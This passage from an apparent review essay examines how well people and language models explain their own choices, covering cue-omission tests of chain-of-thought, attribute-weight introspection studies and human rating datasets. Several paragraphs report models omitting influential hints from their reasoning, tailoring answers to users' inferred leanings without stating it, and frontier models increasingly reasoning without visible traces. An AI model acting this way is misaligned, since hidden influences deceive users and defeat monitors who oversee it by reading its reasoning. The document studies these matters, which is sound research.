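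DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. In the passages that Lee read, it usually used these words to describe its own reasoning. Without any background information, it had matched only 23% of the answers correctly, which is worse than the 33% that guessing would average, yet its average stated confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%, and used such words in 18 of 96 explanations.

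A model that makes more mistakes has more to criticize, which explains part of the difference. But that can't be the only reason, because Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did almost as badly as DeepSeek V4 and used such words in only 5 of 113 and 2 of 114 explanations. How much a model criticizes itself seems to depend more on its style than on its judgment. The experiment used only three texts, chosen because they defy expectations, so it provides little evidence about how well these models guess ages in general.

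The confessions are also weak evidence of self-knowledge, even if they are true. When DeepSeek V4 wrote them, the conversation already showed that a teenager had written the formal answer and that the model had guessed otherwise. Anyone with those two facts could suggest that the model had stereotyped teenagers as casual writers. Lee did not test whether the admission improved the model's next attempt in the same conversation.

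Models' reports about themselves can also change when their situation does not. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models a task that was impossible because a program rejected everything they submitted. With every action, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7. Some runs included a tool described as clearing the model's "processing strain" and returning it to a neutral state, but the tool only returned a message saying it had worked. After using it, models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had much less effect, which suggests that the drop was not just ratings falling back after a peak.

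The tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when the tool returned a neutral message. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

Szeider considers two explanations. The models may have written what the tool's description led them to expect, or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported correctly, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a model's report of less strain is poor evidence that its task is going better. The models rated a state rather than giving reasons for a choice, so the ratings bear on confabulated reasons only by analogy, as evidence that a suggestion in the prompt can shape what a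 model says about itself.

### Does an omitted cue make an explanation false?

An explanation that leaves out the cue may be incomplete but correct in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests confuse incomplete explanations with incorrect ones. Any explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, as Jacovi and Goldberg also pointed out. A reader who wants to check the answer to a science question may not care that a professor's opinion swayed the model.

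They tested the argument on three small models, whose traces omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. When they replaced those traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of the tests, so at least some of the traces had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint. A further analysis found that part of a hint's effect could pass through a trace that never named it. For example, a hint might lead a model to weigh the facts differently, and the slanted discussion might then produce the answer.

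They also had the models explain each answer many times, reasoning that if the explanations were merely incomplete, some would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87^16) of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a reader normally sees only one explanation. Extra attempts hardly increased the chance that a model would mention hints in metadata or visual marks.

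The objection is right that a common inference is wrong, since an explanation can leave out the cue and still give reasons that influenced the answer. But those reasons cannot by themselves account for the change of answer, because the model had the same facts without the cue and chose differently. How much the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone checking a physics answer does not need to know about the cue, but a rejected loan applicant has a strong interest in knowing that the decision would have been different if they had another religion.

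Another objection concerns the kind of task. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so its trace can leave things out. On a hard problem, the model may need the trace to store intermediate results, and a monitor who reads it would then see much of the real work. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a complex enough task may require the trace, but they point out that even then it may omit something that affected the answer. For example, the judges that Brown and colleagues tested did real investigations, but the note still decided the verdict.

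Hard tasks may also be offering less protection than before. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

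Critics can also say that the cues are artificial. Few real questions include a professor's opinion, and a model may treat an odd remark as a test or as noise not worth discussing. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tried more natural cues on 15 openly available models. They asked for opinions on contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and gave the model information about the user's leanings. Sometimes a summary stated the leaning outright, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search.

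They then counted how many traces stated a decision to tailor the answer, looking only at answers that matched the user's leaning. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the leaning, and less often when it came through a tool. The tool gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one version of OLMo. Some answers may have matched the user's leaning by chance, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. The scenarios were also invented, and the researchers had written the tool call in advance. Even so, tests that put artificial hints in the user's message appear to overstate how openly models report influences that arise in their ordinary work.

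## Comparing reported weights with measured weights

An experiment with a planted influence can show that people left out a cause, but not whether the rest of their account was right. To check the rest, researchers can have someone make many choices between options that differ in several known ways. They then calculate how much each difference affected the choices and compare the result with the person's own estimate. Unlike the stocking experiment, this method gives a result for each person and can show that someone's estimate was right.

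### Calculating attribute weights

An attribute weight is a number for how strongly one feature of the options moves someone's choices. Suppose a renter repeatedly chooses between two homes, each with a score from 0 to 1 for size, quiet and kitchen. The usual model of these choices is:

P(A) = sigmoid(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃))

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two homes' scores for size, w₁ is the weight on size, and the other terms do the same for quiet and kitchen. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with each option's score written as a weighted sum of its attributes. With invented numbers, one choice might look like this:

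| | Size | Quiet | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Home B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Difference (A − B) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution (weight × difference) | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is 0.75, so this renter would choose A about three times in four.

Researchers don't know the weights in advance, and a single choice of A fits many sets of weights. With a hundred choices, a computer can search for the weights that make those choices most probable. This works only if the attributes vary separately. If the larger home were always the quieter one, researchers couldn't tell from any number of choices whether size or quiet mattered.

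The renter then rates how much each attribute counted, from 0 to 100. If a renter with the fitted weights in the table answers 80 for size, 30 for quiet and 10 for kitchen, the answers are almost exactly right, and their correlation with the fitted weights is 0.99. If a renter with the same fitted weights answers 50 for size, 90 for quiet and 20 for kitchen, the correlation is 0.05. These answers imply that the second renter should prefer home B, which is much quieter, but this renter will usually pick A.

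Weights describe a tendency over many choices. When two homes are the same size, size doesn't affect the choice between them, however much the renter cares about it, and the renter may choose the quieter one. A renter could therefore report their weights perfectly and still give a false reason for one choice.

### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues used this method in five studies with 1,144 people in the United States (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025). In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two real films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and nearby traffic or the quality of a film's plot and dialogue. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it. Afterwards they reported how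 much weight they had given each attribute.

They also reported how they had combined the attributes. People often take shortcuts instead of adding up weighted scores. They may go by a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts, their combinations and the full weighted sum make six possible methods, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time.

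| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than experts expected. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, averaging 0.32. The experts' predictions about method were more accurate. They expected 36% of people to be fully correct.

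About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The table shows that the averages are only slightly lower without these people. The other result looks worse for self-report, since most people got at least part of their method wrong. But when Morris and colleagues tested the fitting procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the shortcuts correctly for only about 80 to 90% of them, so even a perfectly accurate report would sometimes have counted as wrong.

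Earlier studies of this kind, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, often found less self-knowledge. Researchers assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, but only 40% of participants in the newer study did. If someone chooses based on quiet alone and says so, a researcher who fits a full weighted sum to their choices may wrongly conclude that they lack self-knowledge.

### Do people know their weights better than an observer?

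Accurate reports don't prove that people observed how they made their decisions. A renter could remember repeatedly picking the larger home and infer that size mattered. In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore paired new participants with people who had already taken part. These observers saw all 100 of their partner's choices and, unlike their partners, earned a bonus for estimating the weights accurately.

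The observers did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, but they were clearly less accurate than the people who made the choices. Those people also correctly named the method they had used more often than observers did. These results are the kind of evidence Nisbett and Wilson asked for, and they support privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own processes that an observer with the same outside information lacks.

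The advantage could still come from knowing private facts about oneself, such as having always hated small rooms, rather than from introspection. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled their partner in age, race and other characteristics. The researchers acknowledge that these results are not conclusive. They suggest a harder test that would shift people's weights with a subtle visual cue and check whether their reports shift too.

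Carlson and colleagues made a similar comparison for motives in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The two correlated strongly, and people were again more accurate than observers. When the researchers changed people's social preferences, the reports changed accordingly, which is hard to explain if people were only repeating a fixed theory about themselves. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to benefit others, so self-reports are less reliable for motives that people want to have or want not to have.

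Accuracy also varied widely between individuals. In the study by Morris and colleagues, some participants were almost perfect and others did worse than chance. How participants chose and how well they understood the questions made some difference, but these factors and how well the fitted model matched their choices together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal traits the researchers measured, including reasoning ability and how much insight people believed they had, predicted accuracy. A developer therefore could not use these traits to select self-aware raters.

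The high averages apply to people who were paying attention, because Morris and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their 1,500 recruits for reasons such as failing comprehension questions or often leaving the page. Making 100 similar choices from a table may also encourage people to settle on a simple rule and follow it deliberately. A rule like "take the quieter one" is a conscious thought, and Wilson's later view allows that people have privileged access to causes of that kind. The researchers raise this worry and reply that people who used more complex strategies were still accurate.

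People can also overstate how many things they considered. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examined human feedback for AI, found that participants whose decisions depended on very few features still reported relatively many as relevant. A rater who lists accuracy, clarity and tone may likewise have relied on only one or two of them.

### When do people want AI to write their emails?

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They asked 50 people who regularly handle work email to imagine being a project manager. Each person saw 15 pairs of requests and, for each pair, chose the request they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. In one request, a director needed new percentages on a slide for a call in an hour. In another, the chief legal officer wanted a plan for new compliance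 rules by the end of the following month. The 16 requests covered every combination of urgent or not, laborious or easy, important or less important sender, and routine or unusual.

People preferred AI help with laborious emails. How strongly they favoured a request had a correlation of about 0.60 with effort and zero with urgency. Yet when people ranked the four attributes at the end, urgency came first on average. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences and conclude that designers should learn from what users do instead of asking them.

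The rankings hardly support the word "inversion". On a scale from 1 (most important) to 4 (least important), people gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, which is almost equal. They were right to rank effort highly, but may have been wrong to rank urgency about as high.

The zero correlation for urgency is also uncertain. Lai and colleagues calculated it from only 16 requests, and by the usual approximation that result is compatible with true values between about −0.5 and 0.5. It also pools everyone's choices, so opposite effects could cancel out, as in the job-applicant experiment. Some participants may have wanted help with urgent emails while others wanted to write those themselves. Lai and colleagues also compared stated and revealed preferences person by person and found little agreement, but 15 comparisons are very few for estimating four weights. Morris and colleagues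 used 100 choices because their simulations showed they needed that many to measure nine weights.

To find out what the mismatch costs, Lai and colleagues predicted people's choices with three fixed sets of weights.

| Basis for the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
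| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Out of 750 choices, the best set of weights predicted about 27 more correctly than the worst. The best set had an advantage because Lai and colleagues had derived its weights from those same choices. The set based on people's statements exaggerates the difference they reported between urgency and effort, giving urgency a third more weight when the average ranks were almost equal.

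People also wrote a reason after each choice. Urgency was the most common theme, appearing in 20% of these reasons, and 66% of people mentioned it in the final survey. Lai and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that people rebuilt their reasons from memory. But the survey asked about all 15 choices together, so someone who had cited urgency for three of them (20%) would be right to mention it.

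This study is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge what drives their choices. But it shows that a reason many people give can have no measurable effect on the group's choices, which is a problem for anyone who designs a product around that reason.

People's comments can also improve a model of their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) translated fitted weights into plain language and let people edit them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, with about 450 people each, the edited weights predicted people's other choices better than the unedited ones did. So these people knew something about their preferences that the model had not learned from their choices. They were correcting a draft, which is probably easier than describing their preferences from scratch.

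### Models that learn invented tastes

Researchers have to estimate a person's weights from choices, but they can train a language model to use weights they have set, which also lets them rule out a lucky guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo to buy. They drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples did not include the weights.

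The models learned the tastes well. The weights fitted to their choices between new options correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't see any earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the answer from them.

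| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes: original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Invented tastes: after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Invented tastes: after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own tastes: before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own tastes: after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

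The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the invented tastes, so common sense can't explain why the fine-tuned models did better. Still, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights, which means many individual reports were far off.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlations rose to about 0.75. Macbeth's preferences in condos give no information about Thor's preferences in refrigerators, so the models must have become better at reporting what they had already learned from the choices.

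The improvement also carried over to 100 new characters who had not appeared in any training, where the models had to rely on their own assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. This result matters more in practice, because developers want to know about tastes they didn't intend, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model's own tastes probably follow common sense, so common sense could guide both its choices and its reports, and the training may have taught it to express common sense in numbers more consistently. A second model's guesses about the same weights, like the observers' guesses about other people's, would help to settle whether common sense explains the improvement. Both tests also used the same kind of choice and question, so they don't show that a model trained this way would explain other behaviour any better.

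Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' figures are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure is a single correlation across all the characters and attributes.

### Stored fact or observation?

A model could report its weights accurately without observing how it chooses. It may learn from fifty of Macbeth's choices that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as a person who read them would. It can then state this when asked, regardless of how it picks a condo. On this account, the model resembles the paid observers more than the person who made the choices, except that it saw the choices during training.

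Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention changes a model's internal state and also makes the model report the change, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Plunkett and colleagues had already conceded that their fine-tuning might have had this effect. The model couldn't have inferred the weights from common sense, because they were random, or by rereading its choices, because it reported the weights in separate conversations. But it could still have been repeating a fact about the weights that it stored during fine-tuning.

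Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the experiment with strong controls but set a higher standard. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own processing, not just use it. They compare this to a program that can get a description of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only calculates with them.

Lindsey is more sympathetic to the idea that models observe themselves. In related experiments, researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Another group got the same self-description by adding a single learned pattern to a model's activations, without changing the rest of the model. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such reports come at least partly from introspection. The result makes it less likely that the model stores a self-description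 separately from the behavior. But a pattern that represents risk might make a model both choose risky options and write about risk, without the model observing its own choices.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models and found that a model can learn to choose accurately before it can report accurately. Partway through training, one model's choices already matched the invented tastes well (0.82), but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. Later in training, its choices had improved a little, to 0.92, and its reports had improved much more, to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. Smaller models given the same training learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately. So a model that has learned a taste can't necessarily state it, and testing its choices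 doesn't show whether its reports are accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues also checked whether choosing and reporting relied on the same trained parts of the network. They compared 32 accurate reporters with 32 inaccurate ones that chose equally well. The similarity between the parts used for each task averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to certify any single model as an accurate reporter, and some accurate reporters showed little sharing. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its weights correctly through a mechanism unconnected to its choices. Bortolotti made a similar point about people when she argued that a confabulated explanation could be true by accident.

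Even if choosing and reporting draw on the same stored taste, Singh and colleagues could deny that the model introspects. But a shared source is most of what matters to someone who wants to know what drives the model's choices, because the report should then change when the taste does. A report based on a separately stored fact could become outdated the next time a developer trains the model.

### Why listed attributes are easier to report

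Models also report their weights moderately well without special training, provided that they are given the attributes. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four named attributes, such as safety and efficacy. The model gave its choice and the attribute it said mattered most in a single line, for example "A. Safety."

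Freedman and Toni fitted weights to each model's earlier choices and used them to calculate which attribute contributed most to each new choice, as in the table of homes. The fitted weights predicted 80% of the new choices. The model named the largest contributor 61% of the time. Many of the mismatches were near-ties. The model named some other attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, but only 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

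In 314 cases where the model named an attribute other than the one with the largest fitted contribution, the researchers removed one attribute from the description and asked the model again. Removing the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. The named attribute was usually less important, but it often did influence the choice.

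These results are much better than those for shoppers who never mentioned position or model judges who never mentioned dates, but the tasks were also much easier. Morris, Plunkett, and Freedman and Toni all showed the chooser a short list of named attributes and then asked about those same attributes. The chooser therefore knew which causes to consider, and all of them were respectable reasons. Nisbett and Wilson asked an open question about an influence that hardly anyone would think of, let alone offer as a reason. The task in Lai and colleagues falls in between, because the requests never used words like "urgent" or "high effort" and people had to infer these qualities from the story. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that in ratings of chatbot answers, where nobody lists the attributes either, the match between stated priorities and choices depends heavily on how researchers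 measure each attribute.

A high correlation also provides no evidence about influences missing from the list. Morris and colleagues put the two homes in random order and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. These are sensible precautions for measuring weights, but they set aside the effect of position, which is the influence the stocking shoppers denied. A renter might report all nine weights perfectly and still lean slightly towards the home on the right without knowing it. Researchers could include a term for position in the model as easily as one for size, and then ask people to estimate that weight as well.

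## What raters say and what their ratings reward

People who rate AI text read whole answers, which differ in many ways at once. Developers and academics have published large collections of these ratings, often with the raters' comments, so researchers can compare what raters say with what they rate highly. The ratings are real judgments by thousands of people, but nobody varied one feature at a time, so the analyses find associations and can only suggest causes.

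### Length in the PRISM ratings

PRISM is a public dataset of ratings collected in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to rate how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Seven matter here: being factual, helpful, safe, well written and creative, reflecting the participant's values, and covering several viewpoints. Most participants then held about six conversations. In each, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

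*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analysed 29,347 of these answers, scored by 1,396 people. The researchers measured twelve features of each answer and compared only answers to the same message, which removes differences between people and topics. They also controlled for which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen.

Length carried the most weight, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than another scored 5.56 points higher if the two were alike on the other features. Relevance to the message had a weight of 3.69 points, and lists and headings had a weight of 1.93. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered an answer's score by 2.14 points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

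Longer answers may often have been more useful, so the length weight does not show that people rewarded padding. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and a length limit cut off 13% in mid-sentence. Participants also asked for more detail far more often than for less. When they later rated two answers from the same model, the weight on length was only 1.84, though still clearly above zero.

### Little self-knowledge, or the wrong measurements?

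The researchers then tested whether people who said a quality was important also rewarded it more. For each quality, they designed a measure that a computer could calculate from the text, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality, or of cautionary phrases for safety. Stated importance made almost no difference. When a person rated a quality one standard deviation higher relative to the others, the weight on its text measure rose by an average of 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

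The mismatch could arise because people have little insight into what they reward, or because the measurements missed what people meant. Someone who values factual answers has no reason to reward capital letters, and the count of numbers and capitals had almost no relationship with how factual participants found an answer. Measurements closer to what people perceive should improve the match if poor measurement is to blame, but should not help much if poor insight is.

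The researchers therefore measured each quality in two more ways. They combined all twelve text features into the mixture that best predicted how participants perceived that quality. They also used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, such as how factual they found its answers in general.

| Measure of each quality | Average rise in its weight when people rated the quality as more important |
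|---|---|
| One text feature designed for it | 0.00 points |
| A mixture of twelve text features | 0.33 points |
| Other people's opinions of the model | 0.85 points |

These figures come from an analysis that included all three measures at once, so the first differs slightly from 0.09. People who cared more about factuality gave higher scores to models that others found factual. The models' general quality does not explain this well, because the average effect fell from 0.93 to −0.06 when the researchers mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing the importance of safety with opinions about creativity.

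The second explanation therefore fits the data better, but not decisively. The 0.33 for the mixture is not reliably different from either of the other two figures. Opinions averaged over many people are also less noisy than a measurement of one text, which could explain part of the improvement. Finally, opinions of the 21 models on different qualities were highly correlated, at 0.92 on average, so it was hard to separate a factual model from a helpful one.

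The better match also doesn't show what made an answer seem factual. Participants found longer answers more factual and thought they covered more viewpoints. A participant who says "I value factual answers" may therefore be right that they prefer answers that seem factual, without knowing that length helps an answer seem that way.

### Requests for shorter answers

Participants could also comment on each conversation, and some mentioned length unprompted. The researchers wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. They missed about four-fifths of the requests that a human coder found, and about a quarter of the requests they detected were false alarms.

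Even by this rough measure, people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of requests. The association remained when the researchers used only earlier conversations, so participants were not merely summing up ratings they had just given. By contrast, how each person ranked the qualities on the seven sliders had no detectable association with the weight they gave length.

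However, a person's request about length had no detectable relationship with how they had treated length in the same conversation. The comment may have been about a later answer, or all of the opening answers, including the favourite, may have been too long. In either case, "I wish these were shorter" could accurately describe the person's taste but poorly explain the choice they had just made.

Knowing someone's tastes helped little in predicting their choices. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's comments about concrete features raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their slider settings did not detectably improve it. A better general model, also without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Six conversations may be too few to learn much about anyone, but a developer with that amount of data would gain more by improving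 the general model than by asking people about their priorities.

### Reasons given for particular choices

After each conversation, PRISM participants rated their favourite opening answer on the seven qualities, then rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. They said nearly all of them had mattered, with average importance ranging from 62 out of 100 for creativity to 83 for helpfulness and good writing. These answers, like those in *Moral Change or Noise?*, may overstate how much people considered.

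The reasons closely followed people's impressions. When someone found an answer unusually factual, they also tended to say that factuality had mattered more than usual. The association between reasons and impressions was 0.55 on a scale similar to a correlation, while the association between reasons and the matching text measures was only 0.03. Participants gave their impressions and reasons together, after the whole conversation and only for the answer they had preferred. The ratings would look much the same whether people chose an answer because it seemed factual or liked it for some other reason and then credited it with being factual.

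Professional raters often write reasons instead of moving sliders. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public collections of such reasons, which the chip company Nvidia released. More than 6,400 people helped produce its 40,476 comparisons. At least three people judged each pair of responses, said how much better one was, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words.

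The instructions largely determined the form these justifications could take. Raters first scored each response for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then had to rank the pair by overall helpfulness first, correctness second and clarity third. Length could directly affect the ranking only if the responses were otherwise tied. Raters had to open the justification with a set phrase indicating which response was better and by how much, and to avoid vague remarks and first-person statements.

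Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications contained words linked to each quality. They made the same count for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, whose justifications were more than twice as long.

| Quality | Some of the words counted | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3, code only | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | clear, irrelevant, format | 49.5% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| Correctness | accurate, complete, missing | 49.4% | 55.1% | 67.7% |
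| Length | concise, detailed, long | 31.2% | 38.0% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | useful, instruction | 16.5% | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | simple, depth | 9.2% | 12.5% | 17.1% |

These percentages don't measure how much weight raters gave each attribute. Raters named every quality more often when they had more room to write, which isn't evidence of what influenced their choices. They mentioned length more often when judging code, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an instruction to check whether the code had enough comments. The count also misses any reason that raters expressed in different words.

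Nearly a third of the justifications mention length or detail, even though raters had instructions to keep length out of most rankings. The raters may still have followed those instructions. "Detailed" is as ambiguous as a model judge's "more thorough", and a rater who calls a response too long may be objecting to irrelevant material, which the guidelines treated as a fault in clarity.

These texts are justifications in the strict sense, since they argue that a ranking follows the guidelines. The ban on first-person statements even rules out a sentence such as "I was drawn to the longer one". Still, the procedure may have brought the stated reasons closer to the actual causes of the rankings. Someone who scores correctness, compares the two scores and ranks the responses accordingly is following a conscious rule, and people seem to report such rules fairly well. Researchers could check this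 by using each rater's scores and rankings to estimate how much weight the rater gave each quality, then seeing whether the rater's justifications name the qualities with the most weight.

### Finding features without guessing them first

Researchers who choose features in advance can miss the ones they did not think of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the features in seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

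They used a language model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features. It learned 32 features for each dataset and used about four of them to describe the difference between any two responses. At this stage it had no information about which response the rater had preferred.

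Next, GPT-5 read five pairs on which a feature was strongly active and described the difference in a phrase, such as "uses narrative prose, not lists". A smaller model used this description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues discarded the feature if the labels did not match its activity. Finally, they calculated how much each remaining feature changed the chance that a response would win, holding length constant.

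The features captured much of what can be predicted about raters' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features scored 0.672 on average and a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That share ranged from 93% for LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, to 30% for the Anthropic dataset that Wu used.

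On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover diverse values, writing prose instead of lists lowered it by 48 points, and emphasising environmental sustainability lowered it by 34. When Movva and colleagues read the sustainability examples, they found that the advice was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, someone who had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was advised to rent clothes or shop at thrift stores. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the drop, because three-quarters of the dataset's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

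A rater who rejected that answer as "not what was asked" would explain the choice better than the analysis does, since the analysis found only that sustainability in an answer predicts that it will lose. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause the choices. So when a rater's reason disagrees with a measured feature, the rater may still be right.

### Could explanations match without insight?

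Movva and colleagues checked their features against 5,000 written explanations that some Community Alignment raters had given for their choices. For each pair, GPT-5 used descriptions of the four active features to judge whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of them. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were inactive for that pair.

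In one match, a rater said that a list had made a cycling route easier to read, and the most active feature was the use of lists. This reason is believable, since lists did much better than prose in this dataset. But the test would have counted a match even if the list hadn't affected the rater's choice.

An active feature is one on which the two responses differ, and the algorithm selected it without using the rater's choice. Suppose a rater picks the longer response because it is longer, then looks for a reason to give and notices that it contains a list. "I liked the list" matches an active feature, although the list didn't influence the choice. The random features make an easy comparison because the two responses don't differ on them, and few people explain a choice by a difference that isn't there.

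Instructing GPT-5 to ignore direction further weakened the test as a measure of insight, because praise for discussing AI would match a feature described as "does not discuss AI". A person defending a response they had rejected could pass in the same way as someone defending their real choice, since both would mention a visible difference between the texts.

The agreement is therefore good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, which is what Movva and colleagues wanted to check, but it is almost no evidence that raters know why they chose as they did. The 40% of explanations that matched no feature are not evidence of confabulation either, since many explanations were brief and 32 features cannot cover everything a rater might mention.

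A better test would compare features that are equally easy to see. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters prefer prose to lists, against the general trend, and many raters judged enough pairs to estimate their individual preferences. If the raters who consistently pick prose say they like it, while others who see the same differences don't mention them, their explanations would contain some real information about their choices. A further check, based on the observers in the study of homes and films, would be whether someone who had only read a rater's past choices could explain them just as well.

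### Answers made up on the spot

All these comparisons assume that raters have preferences to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect a genuine preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same political questions months apart. On several issues, their two answers were barely related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

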